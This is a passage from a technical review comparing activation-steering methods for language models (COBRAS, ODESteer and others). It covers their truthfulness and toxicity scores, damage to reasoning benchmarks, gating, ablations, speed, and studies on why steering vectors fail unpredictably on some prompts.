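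ODESteer fell behind on Falcon. Its score was ten points lower in Dalili and colleagues' paper than in the original, although the unsteered model scored about 29 in both. Dalili and colleagues don't explain the drop. Their version of ODESteer matched the original's toxicity on Falcon, 0.188, so a general fault in the implementation seems unlikely.

This rerun is the closest thing to an independent replication of ODESteer. A different team ran it, but they used the original code and were proposing a competing method. No outside group seems to have published a rerun of COBRAS.

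### COBRAS and seven other methods

Dalili and colleagues compared eight steering methods. These are the percentages of answers that were both true and informative:

| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| Representation engineering | 28.7 | 36.1 | 43.9 | 65.3 |
| Inference-time intervention | 32.8 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
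| Contrastive activation addition | 37.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| MiMiC | 32.9 | 41.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 67.0 |
| ODESteer | 32.1 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 69.2 |
| Spherical Steering | 37.7 | 60.8 | 63.5 | 61.4 |
| COBRAS | 40.3 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

COBRAS has the highest average score on every model, but its lead is clear only on Llama. It beats the next-best method by 4.6 points there and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on the other models, while its own scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.9 points across runs.

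Helpfulness shows a similar pattern. COBRAS won 59.7% of comparisons on Llama and 57.1% on Mistral, against 56.3% and 54.8% for ODESteer. On Falcon and Qwen, every method was within three points of 50% except Spherical Steering, which lowered Qwen's win rate to 43.6%. COBRAS cut toxicity by 41% to 54% and raised perplexity by at most about two. It had the lowest toxicity on every model except Falcon, where contrastive activation addition scored lower but ruined the text. On Mistral, COBRAS only narrowly beat Spherical Steering, scoring 0.096 against 0.099.

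COBRAS may also have gained from more careful tuning. Dalili and colleagues chose its strength for each model by sweeping values from 0.1 to 1.0 on TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback. They also swept the strength of four baselines, but they ran Spherical Steering, MiMiC and Linear-AcT with the settings from those methods' papers. So the comparison with Spherical Steering could have the same weakness as ODESteer's original comparison with the mean difference.

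### How much of the truthfulness comes from saying less?

On Mistral, COBRAS raised the share of true answers from 41.7% to 85.2%, while the share of informative answers fell from 94.8% to 80.3%. Since the paper also gives the share that are both, one can work out the remaining combinations:

| Answers on Mistral-7B | Unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 36.9% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
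| True but uninformative | 4.8% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
| Untrue | 58.3% | 25.3% | 14.8% |

About a third of COBRAS's gain in truthfulness comes from answers that avoid a falsehood but give little information. Compared with the mean difference, COBRAS gives only 3 more good answers per hundred but 10 or 11 fewer false ones, so whether it is much better here depends on how bad a false answer is. The drop in false answers, which the combined score leaves out, matters more to a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a mistake.

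### The headline scores come without the gate

The settings that give COBRAS its 68.1 on TruthfulQA with Llama greatly reduce the model's scores on other tests. It solves 1.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 48.7% unsteered, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions falls from 61.6% to 48.5%. Dalili and colleagues ran the main comparison without the support gate, which weakens steering on prompts unlike the fitted data, but switched it on for tests outside those data. The next table gives scores before and after gated steering, with every vector fitted on TruthfulQA.

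| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 43.0 → 63.6 | 36.9 → 64.5 | 64.8 → 69.3 |
| Natural Questions | 67.1 → 65.6 | 64.6 → 62.7 | 57.0 → 57.0 |
| TriviaQA | 87.0 → 86.8 | 85.9 → 85.3 | 80.7 → 80.7 |
| MMLU | 61.6 → 61.6 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 70.9 → 70.9 |
| GSM8K | 48.7 → 49.5 | 36.2 → 36.3 | 78.0 → 78.0 |

Most of the truthfulness gain remains, and the other abilities hardly change. But these results mainly show that the gate detects unfamiliar prompts, not that steering is harmless on them. On Qwen, the scores on the four outside tests are identical to the unsteered scores at every gate setting tested, which suggests that almost no steering occurred on those tests.

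The gate also has to be set for each model. It applies steering at full strength to a chosen share of ordinary TruthfulQA prompts, which was 70% for Llama, 90% for Mistral and 80% for Qwen. Raising the share from 60% to 90% on Llama increased the TruthfulQA score from 62.1 to 66.3, but lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.9% to 60.3% and on GSM8K from 49.7% to 43.6%.

In the paper's main plots of performance outside the fitted data, only COBRAS has a gate. In a separate experiment on Llama, the four strongest methods all use the same nearest-neighbour gate.

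| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, gate | MMLU, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 61.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 59.8 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 58.2 | 20.4 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 |

With the gate, all four methods go back to the unsteered model's MMLU score of 61.6%. COBRAS's lead over Spherical Steering on TruthfulQA shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.9, and mean difference does slightly better than ODESteer. For someone who wants a more truthful model that can still do arithmetic, adding a gate to an existing method matters far more than choosing among the four.

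However, this simple gate is sensitive to its threshold. Moving the threshold on Llama from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the examples' distances raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5 to 69.2 in a single run, but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral, the original threshold allowed so little steering that the TruthfulQA score reached only 42.7.

### A transfer test that missed the damage

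Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests of ODESteer outside TruthfulQA and found almost no harm. On Llama, accuracy went from 68.0% to 68.3% on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), from 61.8% to 60.9% on MMLU, and from 74.7% to 74.5% on ARC-Challenge (school science). The MMLU result is close to the later paper's 60.4%. But all three tests are multiple choice, and none requires a worked solution as GSM8K does. ODESteer's accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than half.

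The length of the answer may explain the difference, because a small disturbance that barely affects multiple-choice scores can ruin longer reasoning. Suppose each token of a solution has a 0.5% chance of introducing a fatal mistake. A 100-token solution is then correct 61% of the time. If steering raises the chance to 2% per token, a 100-token solution is correct only 13% of the time, while a one-token answer is still correct 98% of the time.

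### Which parts of the methods help?

Both papers tested how much the repeated steps help. When Zhao and colleagues reduced ODESteer to a single step of the same total length, its TruthfulQA scores fell by only 1.1 to 1.8 points on the three models they tried. The one-step version still beat inference-time intervention, the linear method they used for comparison, by 6 to 12 points.

The ODESteer paper attributes this difference to the nonlinear features, but ODESteer also scales each activation to length 1 before fitting. This scaling shrinks the features, which strengthens the effect of the penalty on the probe's weights and may bring the direction closer to the mean difference. Testing a linear probe with the same scaling and penalty would separate these explanations.

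COBRAS scored 64.6 on Llama with one step and 68.5 with ten. On Mistral, the same change raised its score only from 64.6 to 65.0, and on Falcon it did best with two steps. Following a changing direction therefore helps clearly on Llama but only a little in most cases.

The rule for how far to move matters much more. Dalili and colleagues removed COBRAS's alignment coefficient, which reduces steering for activations that already point the desired way. On Llama, with the support gate on, this lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative from 63.6% to 34.3%, mostly because only 52.1% of answers remained informative. Removing the coefficient also lengthens the average step, but shortening the steps to compensate raised the score only to 50.4%.

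Yet the same rule isn't best everywhere. Qwen scored 71.2 with a constant coefficient of one half, higher than with any coefficient that varied with alignment and higher than COBRAS's result in the main comparison.

Replacing the sphere with ordinary flat geometry lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.1 points and cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 15.1%. GSM8K accuracy fell because the flat version of the gate allowed much more steering. The spherical geometry therefore seems to help mainly in distinguishing familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones.

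### The cost in speed

ODESteer slows generation by about 7% on Llama, from 114.8 tokens per second to 106.8. Contrastive activation addition has almost no effect on speed, while TruthFlow nearly halves it. COBRAS increases the time per decoding step by 32%, from 62.5 to 82.7 milliseconds for a batch of ten prompts. The two papers measured speed under different conditions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

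Most of COBRAS's overhead is avoidable. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps instead of ten reduced it to 7% and lowered the TruthfulQA score from 67.5 to 65.7. Keeping all the examples but using only the 64 nearest in each set was worse on both measures, with an overhead of 22% and a score of 61.6. Restricting COBRAS to each activation's neighbourhood therefore lowered the score almost to that of the plain mean difference, which suggests that the method does not work mainly by finding a direction suited to that neighbourhood.

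### Averages hide inputs that move the wrong way

All these scores are averages over questions. COBRAS's gain of 25 points on Llama could mean that 27% of questions improved and 2% got worse, or that 45% improved and 20% got worse. The papers don't give this breakdown, but studies of simpler steering vectors do.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly from input to input, and that steering hardly changes some behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They computed mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 examples of each, and tested them on 500 new prompts. Every prompt was a question with two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", one of which matched the behaviour.

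Their measure is how much steering changes the score of the matching answer token minus that of the other token. For answers one token long, this is the ratio over texts relative to the unsteered model. The change was positive on average but negative for about a third of the prompts, and the negative share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. If the effects followed a bell curve, a third below zero would mean that their standard deviation was about 2.3 times their average.

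More data wouldn't fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends the same work, reports that for most of the behaviours, a vector computed from 150 examples already has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Changing the prompts didn't help either. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of prompting for the examples, with and without instructions, demonstrations or a supplied answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but steered about equally well.

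### Which measures predict failure?

Two properties of the example activations predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own activation difference. For the differences $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the mean is $(1,0)$ and both cosines are 0.45, so the vector is a poor summary of either pair. The other is how well the two sets separate along the steering direction. With $m_\pm$ and $s_\pm^2$ for the means and variances of the activations' positions along that line, the separation is

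$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(s_+^2+s_-^2\right)}}.$$

If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that when either measure was higher, steering tended to have a larger average effect and move fewer prompts in the wrong direction. The rank correlations were statistically significant. Both measures need only the training activations, so they can be computed before steering.

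Part of the link with effect size comes from the length of the mean vector, though. When the individual differences agree in direction, their mean is longer, and the main experiments added the mean without rescaling it. Behaviours with high agreement were therefore also steered with longer vectors. The link with the share of prompts steered the wrong way is better evidence, since lengthening a small steering vector doesn't usually reverse its effect.

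The measures may also be less useful for comparing models, because Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness well in Sadeghi and Becker's tests despite poor separation. Braun and colleagues used one model and one-token answers, and are unsure whether their findings extend to more flexible edits such as MiMiC.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Even a good predictor for a behaviour doesn't identify the individual prompts on which steering will fail. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (ICML), Gao (2026) argues that it may be impossible to identify them from the steering direction alone. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles, and steering toward one concept also shifts others.

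In this account, every input has a central axis, the main path along which the concept appears. A plane of sideways directions surrounds the axis, and only some sectors of that plane activate the concept readily. A shared steering vector usually has a part along the input's axis and a part across it. In the example with differences $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, a step of length 1 along the mean moves only 0.45 along either pair's own direction and 0.89 across it. Under the hypothesis, one can estimate the size of the sideways part but not whether it falls in a sensitive sector, so the same vector can succeed on one prompt and fail on another.

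Gao examined 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B and reported stable sensitive and insensitive sectors around the inputs. The concept appeared quickly when steering pushed into a sensitive sector and slowly otherwise. Pushing harder sideways made both the concept and the breakdown of the text appear earlier. Pushing only along the axis gave the most stable output. These results support the idea that the effect of a steering direction depends on the input. They are weaker evidence that the sectors can't be predicted, because a method with access to the activation or the later layers might still learn to predict them.

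### Likelihood scores and generated text can disagree

The reliability studies measured the probabilities that models assigned to prepared answers, whereas the TruthfulQA tests of ODESteer and COBRAS scored text that the models generated. Dalili and colleagues used both approaches. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they added up the log-probabilities of each candidate answer's tokens and counted a question as answered correctly if an accepted answer had a higher total than a supplied wrong one.

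The test doesn't divide these sums by length, so it is as sensitive to length as BiPO's loss. If steering lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, a short wrong answer can end up with a higher sum than a longer accepted one.

Such a test also can't detect a reply that isn't among the candidates. A steered model might rank the accepted answer above the wrong one and still write "I have no comment". Because COBRAS made many answers uninformative on TruthfulQA, the stable scores on the two factual tests don't show that the model would still give the facts when asked.

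Cao and colleagues' wealth-seeking example shows the same gap for multiple-choice letters. Llama 2 went on to recommend honesty after giving its letter, and a score based on the letter would not have reflected that.

Generated replies reveal failures that nobody included among the candidate answers. In response to an UltraFeedback prompt about what kind of chicken is a mammal, unsteered Llama explained that chickens are birds. With ODESteer, it invented a multiple-choice list and chose "cowbird", and with Spherical Steering it chose "dog".

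Judging generated text also has problems. When asked where on Earth the sun never shines, Llama steered with MiMiC replied that this was impossible because it would violate the conservation of energy. The reply is right that no such place exists, but its reason is nonsensical, and a judge that can only label it true or untrue has to ignore one or the other. Sampling also adds noise, because the same model can answer differently on the next attempt, whereas the likelihood of a fixed answer is exact. Likelihoods are therefore better for detecting small effects, but claims about how a steered model behaves need generated text.
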